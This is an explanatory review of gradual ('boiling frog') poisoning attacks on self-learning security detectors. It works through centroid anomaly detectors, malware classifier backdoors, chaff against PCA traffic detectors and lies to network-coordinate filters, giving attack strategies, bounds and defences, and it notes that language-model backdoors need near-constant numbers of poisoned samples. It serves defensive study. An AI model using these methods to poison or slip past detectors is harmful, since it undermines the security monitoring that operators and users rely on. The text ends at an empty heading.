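# Gradual poisoning of self-learning security detectors, and human review of model changes

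## What is a self-learning detector, and how can outsiders change it?

In computer security, a detector is a model that marks inputs as harmful or harmless, or as normal or abnormal. Spam filters do this for messages, malware classifiers for files and intrusion detectors for network traffic. Many detectors are self-learning, meaning that after installation they keep training, continuously or at intervals, on data they encounter in use. They can therefore adapt to changes in their surroundings without an expert rewriting their rules. But outsiders supply part of this training data, and some of them are the attackers the detector is meant to stop. Poisoning means placing crafted data where a model will learn from it, so that the model changes in the attacker's favour. In gradual poisoning, which some papers call a "boiling frog" attack, the attacker spreads this change over many updates, each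 too small to look unusual.

### Two detectors

An anomaly detector in front of a web server can represent each request as a list of numbers, such as its length and how often each character occurs, so that every request becomes a point in space. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses a very simple and widely used version. It keeps the average of n past requests, the centre c = (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n. The anomaly score of a new request x is its distance from that centre, ‖x − c‖, and the detector flags the request if the score exceeds a threshold r. Everything inside a ball of radius r around c therefore counts as normal. The method needs no labels or examples of attacks, which makes it attractive for detecting previously unseen attacks.

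A malware classifier learns from labelled files instead. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how these files are usually collected and used. People upload files to a threat intelligence platform, which runs a pool of antivirus engines on each file and combines their verdicts into a label. Security companies acquire the labelled files and may add a small set vetted by their own staff. They then extract features from each file without running it and train the classifier on those features. They need tens to hundreds of millions of samples, partly because harmless software is so varied. The trained classifier scores each new file, and a threshold again turns the score into a verdict.

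Both detectors make two kinds of error. Suppose that 10,000 inputs arrive in a day and 100 of them are attacks (the numbers are invented):

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless inputs | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

The miss rate is the share of attacks that the detector lets through, here 10 in 100, or 10%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, here 99 in 9,900, or 1%. Researchers usually call misses "false negatives" and false alarms "false positives". Even with a 1% false alarm rate, more than half of the day's 189 alerts are false, because harmless inputs far outnumber attacks. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

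### Why and how detectors change in use

Operators update detectors because of concept drift, in which the data, or what counts as harmful, changes over time and an old model becomes less accurate. Attackers cause some of this drift. *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection, describes how malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public scanning services and revise them until nothing flags them. Much of the drift has nothing to do with attacks. In *Managing Concept Drift in Online Intrusion Detection Systems with Active Learning*, Camarda, De Paola and colleagues give the example of a university whose classes and exams moved online during the COVID-19 pandemic and later moved partly back, so traffic from before the pandemic no longer showed what was normal. Retraining helped in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*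 (2026), where even the weakest of the periodically retrained classifiers beat the best of those left unchanged.

An anomaly detector updates most quickly when it recalculates its centre after every data point. If it keeps all past points, a new point x moves the centre from c to c′ = (1 − 1/n)c + x/n, where n grows by one each time. Each new point then counts for less than the one before, and the detector slowly loses its ability to adapt. The usual remedy is a training window of fixed size, in which x replaces an old point x_old and the centre becomes c′ = c + (x − x_old)/n. Kloft and Laskov consider several rules for choosing which point to replace, such as the oldest, a random one, or the one nearest to the new point.

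Operators tend to update larger models in batches. Some discard the old model and train a new one on recent data, while others refine the model they have. Retraining on the whole history takes more computation every month, but training a neural network only on new attacks can make it forget how to detect old ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, address this with a replay buffer, a small store of past examples that they mix into every update.

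A classifier also needs labels for the new data. Antivirus engines supply them in the malware pipeline, and mail users supply them by pressing a "report spam" button. Analysts give better labels but can examine few samples, so developers choose the samples they expect to help most. Camarda and colleagues send the analyst the records for which the model's predictions are least certain. A detector can use its own predictions to label the rest. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) combines the two methods. Analysts label a few informative samples, developers retrain the model, and the retrained model then labels the remaining files that it classifies with high confidence. This reduces the analysts' work, but nobody reviews those high-confidence labels, so an attacker who can make the model misclassify a file with high confidence also avoids the analyst.

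Self-labelling can go wrong without any attacker. *LFreeDA* (2025) calls it "self-poisoning" when a detector trains on its own mistakes and the errors spread. The severity depends on the data. *SEED* (2026) compared the detector's labels with an analyst's on three malware collections. On one collection, the two kinds of labels worked about equally well when the share of labelled data was low, but on another the detector got worse as it added more of its own labels.

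### The path of one outside input

In the web server example, suppose the radius is 10 and the training window holds 1,000 requests. The detector would flag a particular attack request because it would score 12. The attacker holds it back and sends a harmless request that lies in the same direction from the centre, at a distance of 9.9. Its score is below 10, so it passes and enters the training window. It replaces an old request, which for simplicity we assume lay exactly at the centre. The centre moves towards the attack by 9.9/1,000, or 0.0099, and the attack's score falls from 12 to 11.9901.

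The detector would still flag the attack. But the boundary has moved with the centre, so the next crafted request can lie slightly further out and still count as normal. Training only on points that the detector has accepted does not help. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) analysed such a detector in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* and found that the attacker's best move was to place points at the edge of the ball, on the line towards the target. They also noted more generally that a continuously trained detector changes its decision rule by design, which gives an adversary a chance to shape the change, and that such gradual attacks may be hard to detect.

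The path is longer in the malware pipeline. In the attack that Severi and colleagues studied, the attacker adds a chosen combination of feature values to harmless programs and uploads them to a threat intelligence platform, where antivirus engines correctly label them harmless. A security company acquires the files and trains a new classifier on them, and the classifier learns to associate the combination with harmless software. The attacker later builds the same combination into real malware. This is called clean-label poisoning, and checking the labels does not reveal it because every label is correct.

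Neither attacker has broken into anything. Kloft and Laskov compare this to file permissions, where the attacker cannot "write" to the training data but can "append" to it by sending new data. Write access would allow worse attacks. When Ariffin and colleagues flipped the labels inside their replay buffer, accuracy fell from 0.9995 to 0.0053. An operator can protect a stored file from such changes with ordinary access controls, but these don't stop an attacker from sending the kind of traffic the server is meant to receive.

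Commercial web firewalls from F5, Imperva and others also learn permitted behaviour from live traffic, and they require evidence before accepting it, such as enough observations, several sources, or a spread over time. *WAPP* (2026) tested how much poisoning makes this type of learning fail when the traffic is unfiltered. For the username field of a deliberately vulnerable test application, the learned rules became "degraded" on the study's scale when 0.2% of the training traffic was poisoned and "broken" at 0.5%, or roughly two and five crafted requests alongside 990 harmless records. The experiment assumed that these requests had already passed the firewall's other rules unflagged. It also used controlled applications with small data sets, so the percentages can't be used to predict results on a busy site. In the same study, the rules learned for a free-text field let attacks through even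 without poisoning, because legitimate input varied so widely.

### Poisoning and evasion, misses and false alarms

Poisoning is easy to confuse with evasion, in which the attacker disguises one input after training so that the unchanged model misjudges it. Poisoning changes the model itself, which can help many later attacks. The attack of Severi and colleagues, which researchers call a backdoor, needs both steps because the attacker must plant the feature combination in the training data and then put it into each piece of malware.

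Barreno and colleagues built this distinction into a taxonomy with three axes. An attack is "causative" if it influences training and "exploratory" if it does not. It violates "integrity" if it gets harmful inputs accepted, and "availability" if it causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable. And it is "targeted" at particular inputs or "indiscriminate". In 2006 availability covered errors of both kinds. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, tied it more closely to false alarms and illustrated the scheme with spam. Leaving out the third axis, the combinations look like this:

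| | Creates misses (integrity) | Creates false alarms (availability) |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the model (causative) | Innocent messages that use the vocabulary of a coming spam campaign | Spam padded with ordinary words, so that the filter starts to block ordinary mail |
| Leaves the model alone (exploratory) | Spam with disguised wording | Junk that sets off alarms until the operator switches the detector off |

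Their example for the top left cell is a sales pitch, "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The attacker first sends the same words in a harmless order, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only counts words cannot tell the two apart, so if it learns to pass one, it will also pass the other. The attacker must ensure that the filter retrains on the harmless version before the campaign begins.

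The current reference vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), report AI 100-2e2025 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The report sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It keeps integrity and availability as goals and adds privacy, meaning the extraction of information about the model or its training data. It classes poisoning that degrades a model on all samples as an availability attack, and poisoning that changes the model's verdict on a few samples as an integrity attack.

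The NIST report and the older papers sometimes classify the same attack differently. Kloft and Laskov call theirs a causative integrity attack, since its purpose is to get one malicious point accepted. In the NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues list poisoning of centre-based anomaly detectors under availability. The label matters because they also write that availability poisoning is usually detectable from standard performance metrics, which it visibly worsens. Steering an anomaly detector may not visibly worsen them. In the table of counts above, one additional miss would lower overall accuracy from 98.91% to 98.90%. Gradual poisoning that aims to cause a miss therefore fits better under integrity.

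### What the attacker knows, controls and wants

Studies of poisoning make very different assumptions about the attacker, and their results differ accordingly. Kloft and Laskov assume an attacker who knows the algorithm, all the training data and the exact state of the model at every moment. They justify this partly by Kerckhoffs's principle, which says that a security tool should not depend on keeping its workings secret, and partly by noting that someone who can eavesdrop on traffic to the protected server sees roughly what the detector sees. In NIST's terms, this is a white-box attacker. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model but may be able to send it inputs and observe the outputs, and gray-box attackers fall in between. Barreno and colleagues said in 2010 that they would rather overestimate the attacker than underestimate the threat. That is sensible for a defender,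 but an attack that succeeds under such assumptions is weak evidence of what an ordinary criminal could do.

An attacker's control over the training data depends partly on whether they choose the labels, and Severi and colleagues assume they do not in the malware pipeline. It also depends on which features they can alter, because a program must still run after the change. The amount of data the attacker supplies probably matters most for gradual poisoning. In Barreno and colleagues' 2006 model, every training point comes from the attacker, a worst case that no busy server would match. Kloft and Laskov also study attackers who supply only a fixed fraction of the traffic. *WAPP* adds the number of sources and the timing, from short bursts to slow traffic and repeated waves.

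A spammer who needs to get only one of many variants through has an easier task than one with a single fixed message. Most attackers who want the detector to miss an attack also want to stay unnoticed, which limits them. As the ball of normal requests moves towards the attack, some honest requests end up outside it, and the false alarm rate rises. Kloft and Laskov therefore also analyse a case in which the attack may not push false alarms above a set level, since they assume that an operator who sees too many will step in.

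## How far can many small inputs move a detector?

In the web server example, one crafted request moved the detector's centre by about a thousandth of its radius. The distance a long series of such requests can move it depends on what the detector does with old data and how much honest traffic arrives in between. Kloft and Laskov worked out the effect of both factors for centre-based detectors, mostly with proofs, and then tested their results on recorded web traffic. Most of the results need only a few lines of arithmetic because the detector is simple.

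### The best request to send

The attacker has an attack request A that lies outside the ball of normal requests, and wants the ball to move until A is inside it. Sideways movement doesn't help. Kloft and Laskov therefore measure the attacker's progress by the displacement D, the distance that the centre has moved in the direction of A, in units of the radius:

D = (c − c₀) · a / r

c₀ is the centre before the attack, c is the centre now, and a is an arrow of length 1 pointing from c₀ towards A. If A starts 1.18 radii from the centre, it is 0.18 radii outside the boundary, so the detector accepts it once D reaches 0.18. The attack request in the earlier example had a score of 12 against a radius of 10, so it needs D = 0.2.

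Barreno and colleagues found that the best request lies on the line from the centre to the target, at the edge of the ball (in practice, just inside it). An accepted request can be written as x = c + b, where b is a step no longer than r. Adding x to the training data moves the centre by a fraction of b that the attacker cannot change, so the best b has length r and points straight at A, which gives x = c + r·a. After each update, the attacker repeats the calculation from the new centre.

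This argument only shows that x is the best next step. In the two simplest versions of the detector, choosing x at every step is also the best plan for the whole attack, because the size of later steps doesn't depend on earlier choices, so the attacker gains nothing by taking a smaller step first.

### Keeping all data or only recent data

Suppose that the detector starts with n clean requests and keeps everything it accepts. The first attack request is then one of n + 1 and moves the centre by r/(n + 1). The second moves it by r/(n + 2), and so on. After i attack requests with no honest ones in between, the displacement is

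D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

The inequality holds because each term is smaller than the matching strip of area under the curve 1/x. Turned around, it gives the number of requests that the attacker needs:

i ≥ n(e^D − 1)

The number of inputs an attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance they want to move the detector's centre, because their earlier inputs accumulate in the training data and make the centre harder to move. Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph first proved this in 2006, and at the time it seemed like good news for defenders.

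Barreno and colleagues studied a related case in which the detector retrains in rounds and all the data come from the attacker. Every request in a round must fall inside the current ball, so the centre moves by at most one radius per round, however many requests the attacker sends. Moving it three radii takes at least 27 requests over four rounds, or at least about 10 over ten rounds. These numbers are small because there are no honest data to offset the attacker's, but the trade-off is still useful to an operator, because the less often a detector retrains, the more data the attacker must send to move it a given distance.

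Now suppose that the detector keeps a training window of fixed size n. In the version that is easiest to analyse, which Kloft and Laskov call "average-out", the detector removes a copy of its current centre whenever a new request comes in. The update becomes c′ = c + (x − c)/n. The best request still lies at distance r, so each one moves the centre by exactly r/n, and after i requests

D = i/n.

The hundredth request moves the centre as far as the first. With n = 1,000, the attacker needs roughly these numbers of requests:

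| Displacement D | Fixed window | Unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 180 | 197 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,720 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 19,100 |

Attacking the detector with unlimited memory takes more than six times as much effort as attacking the other when the attack request is far outside the boundary, but nearly the same effort when the request is just outside it.

The same mechanism also slows the detector's adaptation to legitimate changes. If the site's normal traffic changes permanently after the detector has stored 20,000 requests, another 20,000 must arrive before the centre has moved halfway to its new position, even if the detector accepts all the new traffic. A detector with a window of 1,000, which discards its oldest request each time a new one arrives, finishes the move after 1,000. It adapts faster because every new request, including a crafted one, gets a weight of 1/n, where n is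 the window size. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large window as a compromise, which slows both the attacker and legitimate adaptation by the same factor.

### Does it matter which old request the detector discards?

Discarding a random request from the window doesn't restore any protection. The discarded request lies at the centre on average, so the expected displacement is again i/n.

Discarding the oldest request is, if anything, slightly worse. The detector first discards honest requests scattered around c₀, behind the centre that the attacker has already moved, and losing them moves the centre a little further forward. The update rule then gives about 166 requests for D = 0.18, compared with 180.

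A more promising rule is to discard the stored request nearest to the new one. If the attacker keeps sending requests to the same region, they should mostly replace each other. Each stored request has a cell, the part of the ball closer to it than to any other stored request. A new request replaces the one whose cell it falls in, so the attacker gains at most about the width of a cell. The best crafted request is now in the far corner of a well-chosen cell.

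The size of the cells depends on the number of dimensions, which is how many numbers describe a request. A hundred points fill a flat disc quite densely but lie far apart in a hundred dimensions. Kloft and Laskov roughly estimate the radius of a cell in d dimensions as r/n^(1/d). With n = 100, that is a tenth of the ball's radius in two dimensions and about 95% of it in a hundred. They also ran simulations on artificial data with various numbers of dimensions up to 100, each time starting with 100 points and adding 500 attack points. The displacement always grew linearly, and it grew faster in higher dimensions, which is consistent with this estimate. The rule did about as well as unlimited memory with few dimensions, over the range they tested, but worse than average-out with many.

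Web requests vary in enough dimensions for the attack to run at nearly full speed. In the experiments described below, the detector counts three-byte sequences, of which there are 256³, or almost 17 million. Real requests use only a small part of this space, but Kloft and Laskov still needed about 250 dimensions to capture 99% of the variation among 1,000 requests.

Under this rule, if the ball moves completely away from a stored request's cell, no acceptable request can ever replace that request. The stored request then stays in the window and holds the centre back, so an attacker has to replace it before the ball leaves its cell.

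### An attacker who controls only part of the traffic

So far every new request has come from the attacker. On a real server honest requests keep arriving, and this changes the result completely.

Let v be the attacker's share, so that each new request is crafted with probability v and honest with probability 1 − v. Assume for now that honest requests still average out at the original centre c₀ and that the detector accepts all of them. With the average-out rule, a crafted request raises D by 1/n. An honest request pulls the centre back towards c₀, by D/n on average. The expected change in D per update is therefore

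v/n − (1 − v)D/n.

The push stays the same throughout the attack, but the pull grows as the centre moves away. They cancel when D = v/(1 − v). The expected displacement climbs towards this value and never exceeds it, however long the attack lasts. After i updates, now counting honest and crafted requests together, it is

E(D) = [1 − (1 − (1 − v)/n)^i] · v/(1 − v).

The window size n does not appear in the ceiling itself. A larger window only makes the centre approach it more slowly.

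For the attack that needs D = 0.18, with n = 1,000, three different shares give these results:

| Attacker's share | Ceiling on expected D | Does it reach 0.18? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | No |
| 14% | 0.163 | No |
| 16% | 0.190 | Yes, after about 3,450 updates |

The attacker sends about 550 of those 3,450 requests, three times the 180 that were enough without honest traffic. Solving the ceiling for v gives the critical share, D/(1 + D), which is about 15.3% here. The attacker would need half of all traffic to move the centre by a full radius.

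This guarantee is much stronger than the exponential bound for unlimited memory, as Kloft and Laskov say, because below the critical share more effort no longer helps the attacker. But it limits only the average displacement. Honest and crafted requests arrive in random order, so the actual displacement fluctuates around the expected one. For a window of 1,000 and a share of 14%, their bound on the variance allows a long-run standard deviation of up to about 0.026. The limit on that attacker's expected displacement is only 0.017 short of the target, so a patient attacker could succeed by chance. A window of 100,000 reduces the possible standard deviation to about 0.0026. Kloft and Laskov used a window of that size when they simulated an attacker with a 5% share over 500,000 updates, and the displacement followed the predicted curve closely.

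### Stopping when false alarms rise

The detector does not accept all honest requests, although it is convenient to assume that it does. As the ball moves, it leaves some of them outside. The detector does not learn from these requests, so they no longer pull the centre back. This raises the attacker's effective share of the training data, which makes the ball move faster and leave out still more honest requests.

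The resulting false alarms are also a warning sign. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule: if the false alarm rate exceeds a limit α, the operator restores a safe earlier state of the detector and temporarily switches off learning. With this rule, the expected displacement satisfies

E(D) ≤ (v + α(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − α)).

The formula is easier to read after dividing through by 1 − v, which turns it into (v/(1 − v) + α)/(1 − α). For small α, the limit on false alarms simply adds to the old ceiling. An attacker with 14% of the traffic has a ceiling of 0.163 if the operator tolerates no additional honest rejections at all, and 0.169 if the limit is 0.5%. At a limit of 2% the bound is 0.187, which no longer rules out the attack that needs 0.18. (It is only an upper bound, so the attack might still fail.)

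The operator therefore wants a low limit, but if it is too low, learning switches off whenever legitimate traffic fluctuates. An attacker could also trigger the rule on purpose. To choose a limit, Kloft and Laskov attacked a detector that started with a false alarm rate of 0.1% and recorded the highest rate it reached over 10,000 updates for different attacker shares. They set the limit at 0.5%.

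A rate as low as 0.5% is hard to measure. Kloft and Laskov estimated it on a separate set of 500 honest requests, where it corresponds to only two or three requests. In live use, the operator also needs to know which flagged requests were harmless. Kloft and Laskov propose collecting new training data for a period such as 24 hours and letting the detector learn from it only after the operator has a reliable estimate of the rate. The detector then no longer updates after every request, but someone can check each update before it is applied.

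*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) analyses an algorithm for models that learn a series of tasks. The algorithm computes a verification score and rolls the model back if the score is too high. Attacks that trigger a rollback leave no lasting bias, so all the remaining harm comes from attacks that stay below the threshold. The proof assumes that attacks are infrequent, but gradual poisoning may be present in every update.

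### Tests on real web traffic

Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of web traffic at a Fraunhofer research institute and drew 2,950 requests at random from about 145,000. Their attacks were 69 examples of 20 exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing the security of computer systems. They adjusted the attacks to resemble the institute's own traffic apart from the malicious content, so that the detector had to recognise that content.

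They first gave the attacker full control of the incoming data. The detector had a window of 250 requests and used the nearest-request rule, the hardest rule to attack. For each of the 20 exploits, they sent crafted requests until the detector accepted the exploit. This took between 2% and 35% of the window size, or at most about 88 requests.

The centre moved only about half as fast as i/n, but this did not stop any of the 20 attacks. Kloft and Laskov attribute the slower movement to the difficulty of turning an ideal point into an actual request. The ideal point is a list of frequencies for three-byte sequences, and there may be no string of bytes with exactly those frequencies. Even finding the closest match is computationally intractable in general. They approximated it by joining pieces of real requests, which makes the crafted requests long and possibly conspicuous.

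For an attacker with limited control, they measured how far each exploit lay beyond the boundary and calculated the critical share. Five of the 20 results show the range:

| Exploit | Distance beyond the boundary, in radii | Critical share |
|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin overflow | 0.058 | 5.5% |
| AWStats ConfigDir execution | 0.067 | 6.3% |
| PHP include | 0.097 | 8.8% |
| rproxy exploit | 0.155 | 13.4% |
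| IIS 5.0 WebDAV exploit | 0.179 | 15.2% |

Fifteen of the 20 exploits need between 13% and 15%. The accompanying text gives a range of 5% to 20%, but no exploit in the full table needs more than 15.2%.

These distances are all 0.18 radii or less, too short for the exponential growth in effort under unlimited memory to make much difference. If the detector had never discarded any data, the attacker would have had to send at most about 10% more requests. For these exploits, the attacker's share of the traffic matters far more than the length of the detector's memory.

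Kloft and Laskov then simulated attacks with two of the exploits. The most distant exploit, WebDAV, succeeded when the attacker controlled 16% of the traffic and failed at 14%. The theory predicted a threshold of 15.2%. The closest exploit, WebAdmin, succeeded at 6% and failed at 4.5%, and the predicted threshold was 5.5%. This is good agreement for a theory with no adjustable constants, but it is less clear how well the theory would hold on a live server. In the experiment that produced the 0.5% limit, the honest requests were repeated random draws from a pool of 500, so the honest traffic could not drift and the theory's main assumption held.

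Kloft and Laskov also argue that an attacker would find it prohibitively expensive to generate such a large share of the traffic on a highly visible site. The expense depends on the size of the training window. Suppose a site gets a million honest requests a day and its detector keeps only the last 1,000. An attacker with a 16% share of the traffic needs about 3,450 updates, which take roughly four minutes, and sends about 550 crafted requests in that time. If the window instead held a full day's traffic, the same attack would take about three and a half days and some 660,000 crafted requests. The attacker needs a large share only of the traffic that fills the training window, so a brief burst can be enough on a busy site with a short window. A four-minute burst would also end before the operator had a reliable estimate of the false alarm rate, unless the detector held back new data as proposed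 above.

### What the guarantee depends on

The ceiling exists because each request can move the centre by at most r/n, while legitimate requests pull it back more strongly the further it has moved.

The limit on a single request holds only if the radius is fixed. Kloft and Laskov assume that the operator sets the radius by hand after inspecting false alarms, and they warn that if the detector learned its own radius, an attacker could poison that too. A larger radius can reduce false alarms, but it also lets the ball move further in absolute terms, because the ceiling is measured in radii. Barreno and colleagues recommend a tight fit for this reason.

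The pull of honest traffic is the weaker part of the argument. It requires clean data at the start and honest requests that keep averaging c₀, but operators use self-learning detectors because normal traffic changes. If honest traffic shifts towards the attack, it pulls the centre towards the new average instead of c₀. The attacker then has less distance to cover and may succeed with well under the critical share. The bound for the stop-and-restore rule also assumes that honest requests are spread symmetrically around the centre along the direction of the attack.

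Two other assumptions make the result more cautious, namely that the attacker knows everything and that any point in the ball can be turned into a real request. The results also extend to detectors that first transform each request with a fixed mathematical function, called a kernel, which lets the boundary take complicated shapes.

These limits don't extend to neural networks. A neural network learns its own representation of the input, so an update changes the space in which one would measure the displacement. The effect of one example depends on everything the network has learned before, and there is no simple limit like r/n. Honest examples also may not reverse the attacker's changes. If the attacker has changed the model's response to a rare combination of features, ordinary traffic may never contain that combination and so never correct the response.

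*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) was the first systematic treatment of poisoning for models that learn from a stream of labelled examples. The paper covers linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, and leaves neural networks to later work. The attacker knows the whole stream in advance and can alter a limited number of examples anywhere in it to make the classifier less accurate overall. In tests on streams of 400 examples, some drawn from a collection of spam and ordinary email, attacks that used the order of the data generally did more damage than those that ignored it.

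Wang and Chaudhuri found that the most vulnerable classifiers were those whose learning rate, the weight given to each new example, shrank fastest. This seems to contradict the analysis of unlimited memory, where shrinking weights slowed the attack on the centre-based detector. The results differ because of when the attack can begin. Wang and Chaudhuri let the attacker alter the very first examples, while the weights are still large, and their attacks on these classifiers concentrated on the start of the stream. Nelson and Joseph's bound assumes that the detector starts with n clean requests. Slowing down learning over time therefore protects a detector only if its early data are clean. Otherwise, it makes the early poisoning harder to undo.

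Provable limits still cover only simple models. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) developed a general method for calculating an upper limit on the average damage that an attacker can do over the long run by watching a model and adapting to it. As in the analysis above, each new data point comes from the attacker with a fixed probability. A developer can use the limit to decide how much accuracy to give up to reduce the worst-case damage. The method applies in principle to any learning algorithm, but Bose and colleagues could calculate the limit only for linear classifiers and for estimates of an average, which are essentially the centre-based detector.

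Limiting the attacker's share of the training data may be the wrong defense for large neural networks. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) presents evidence that the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor in a language model stays nearly constant as the training data grow, so the required share shrinks. A 5% cap on any one source, which would have stopped all 20 exploits in the web traffic experiments, could therefore let through far more poisoned examples than such a backdoor needs. The result may not carry over to malware classifiers, which are different models, or to attacks that move a decision boundary instead of planting a backdoor.

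## Does gradual poisoning work on realistic anomaly detectors?

Provable limits on poisoning cover only simple models, so for most detectors the evidence must come from experiments. Researchers have tried to poison three kinds of system that learn normal behaviour without labels: a detector that watches traffic volumes on a backbone network, filters that protect a peer-to-peer measurement system, and neural networks that monitor industrial plants. Most of the attacks worked. The main exception is an early study of a water-treatment plant, but its lead author got nearly the opposite result a year later with a different set-up.

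### Backbone networks

The operator of a backbone network, which carries traffic between cities, wants to notice when someone floods part of it. One popular detector records the volume of traffic on every link every few minutes. The volumes tend to rise and fall together, because traffic between two cities crosses several links and most users are active at similar times of day. A few patterns therefore account for nearly all the ordinary variation, even across dozens of links.

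Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these patterns. It treats each set of measurements as a point in space and picks the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. The detector keeps the first few directions and treats variation along them as normal. Whatever remains is the residual:

residual = (y − ȳ) − PPᵀ(y − ȳ)

Here y is the list of current link volumes, ȳ is their average in the training data, and the columns of P are the directions that the detector kept. The detector raises an alarm if the residual's length exceeds a threshold. A flood between two cities adds traffic to an unusual combination of links, so it normally leaves a large residual.

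An attacker can prevent this by making the same combination look like ordinary variation. Suppose there are only two links, which vary independently with variances of 9 and 1, and the detector keeps one direction. PCA picks the direction of the first link. A flood that adds 10 units to each link leaves a residual of 10, all of it on the second link. Before the flood, the attacker sends "chaff", useless traffic that adds either nothing or 4 units to both links, at random in each interval. The chaff makes the two links vary together, which tilts the main direction by 22.5 degrees towards the flood. The same flood now leaves a residual of only 5.4. A detector with a threshold of 7 would have flagged it before the poisoning but misses it afterwards. (In practice the threshold would rise too, because it depends on how much variation is left over, and the chaff increases that.)

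The chaff in this example averages only 2 units per link, but it has to be irregular. A steady 2 units would raise the average without changing the directions of variation, so it would not help the attacker. Doubling the size of the bursts doubles the average volume of chaff but quadruples its variance.

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) tested this on data from Abilene, an American research network with 12 sites. Each week of data contained 2,016 measurements of the traffic volume on 54 links, and the detector modeled normal traffic with four principal components. The attacker controlled one site, sent chaff (junk traffic) from it along a single route for a week, and flooded that route the following week. Without chaff, the detector missed 4% of the floods. Chaff that raised traffic on the affected links by an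 average of 4% doubled the miss rate, and chaff that raised it by an average of 10% increased the miss rate to 24%.

In these results, the attacker watched the traffic entering the network at the compromised site and added chaff when that traffic was already heavy. Adding chaff in random bursts, as in the example above, worked less well. Keeping more than four directions did not protect the detector.

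In the gradual version, the attacker increased the chaff over several weeks. Growth of 5% a week for three weeks gave a 50% chance of evasion. If that growth compounds, the links carry about 16% more traffic by the end, so part of the improvement over the 24% miss rate comes from the extra chaff. A follow-up paper, *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, compared short and long campaigns more directly and found that gradual poisoning needs much less chaff and only moderately more time. This makes sense if the operator retrains the detector every week, because each new model has been trained to treat the previous week's chaff as normal.

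However, PCA may be an unusually easy target. In *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, Ringberg, Soule and colleagues tested PCA on a week of traffic from Abilene and a second backbone, Geant, and found it difficult to tune even without an attacker. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) later developed a more robust replacement.

### Network coordinates

File-sharing programs such as Vuze are designed to download from computers that respond quickly, but measuring the delay between every pair of computers would create too much traffic. A network coordinate system avoids this by giving each computer a position in an abstract space. Every computer measures the delay to a few others, gets their positions, and adjusts its own until the distances roughly match the delays. Any two computers can then estimate the delay between them from their positions alone.

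A hostile computer can push others away from their correct positions by lying about its own. In 2007, Zage and Nita-Rotaru proposed a filter to prevent this. Each computer compares an incoming report with those it has accepted before, on values such as how far the sender has moved and how much error it reports. It rejects any report that falls outside an ellipsoid fitted to that history. The filter resembles the centre-based detector, though it is not an intrusion detector in the usual sense. Both draw a boundary around past data and add everything that falls inside it to the history used for the next decision.

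In *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues defeated this filter by lying in small steps. Hostile computers first reported positions close to their victim's, then reported positions slightly closer to a distant target each time the victim contacted them. The researchers tested the attack on roughly 400 machines in PlanetLab, a worldwide research network of real computers. The median error in the estimated delays was normally 11%. With 5% of the machines hostile, it rose to 28% after two hours and 57% after fourteen. A victim made 720 updates in the first two hours, and only about 36 would have involved a hostile machine.

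The two-hour figure may be optimistic from the attacker's point of view. In a more detailed series of runs, with 11% of the machines hostile, steps of 2 milliseconds took four hours to have any visible effect. Chan-Tin, Heorhiadi and colleagues, in the extended version of *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, tried larger steps as well:

| Step size (ms) | Result with 11% of machines hostile |
|---|---|
| 2 | Error began to rise after about 4 hours |
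| 5 or 10 | Error began to rise after about 2 hours |
| 50 or 100 | Error rose, but to about 40% by the end of the 16-hour run, against 60% with steps of 10 |
| 250 | Attack failed |

The filter stopped large lies but gave no protection overall, because the attacker could choose the step size. After 500 minutes, small lies had produced a 25% error in the filtered system, while completely random lies had produced a 23% error in a system with no filter.

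The extended study also attacked two defences that don't rely only on a computer's own history. The first uses a Kalman filter, which predicts how large a computer's next error should be and rejects reports that deviate too much from the prediction. A group of trusted machines, here 8% of the network, sets the filter's parameters using reports only from one another. The attackers pushed two halves of the network in opposite directions. In simulations with 20% of the machines hostile, a machine's average distance to the centre of the other half grew to 2.2 times its distance to the centre of its own half. The median error hardly changed, so an operator monitoring only that number would not have noticed the attack.

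The second defence, Veracity, has seven witnesses check each reported position and requires at least four of them to find it accurate enough. It then checks whether accepting the report would make the recipient's own position much less accurate. On PlanetLab, with 15% of the machines hostile, the same ratio reached 3 and was still rising when the experiment ended. Veracity rejected none of the false reports, because each lie was smaller than the error Veracity tolerates.

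These effects are larger than the centre-based theory would suggest for such small shares of attackers. In that theory, honest data always pull the centre back to where it began, but here the honest machines move too. When a victim requests an honest neighbour's position, the neighbour may itself have exchanged data with the attackers, and its reply then passes on some of their influence. Some pull remained on PlanetLab, where the two halves never reached the positions the attackers had chosen for them, because each half still pulled on the other.

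### Industrial control systems

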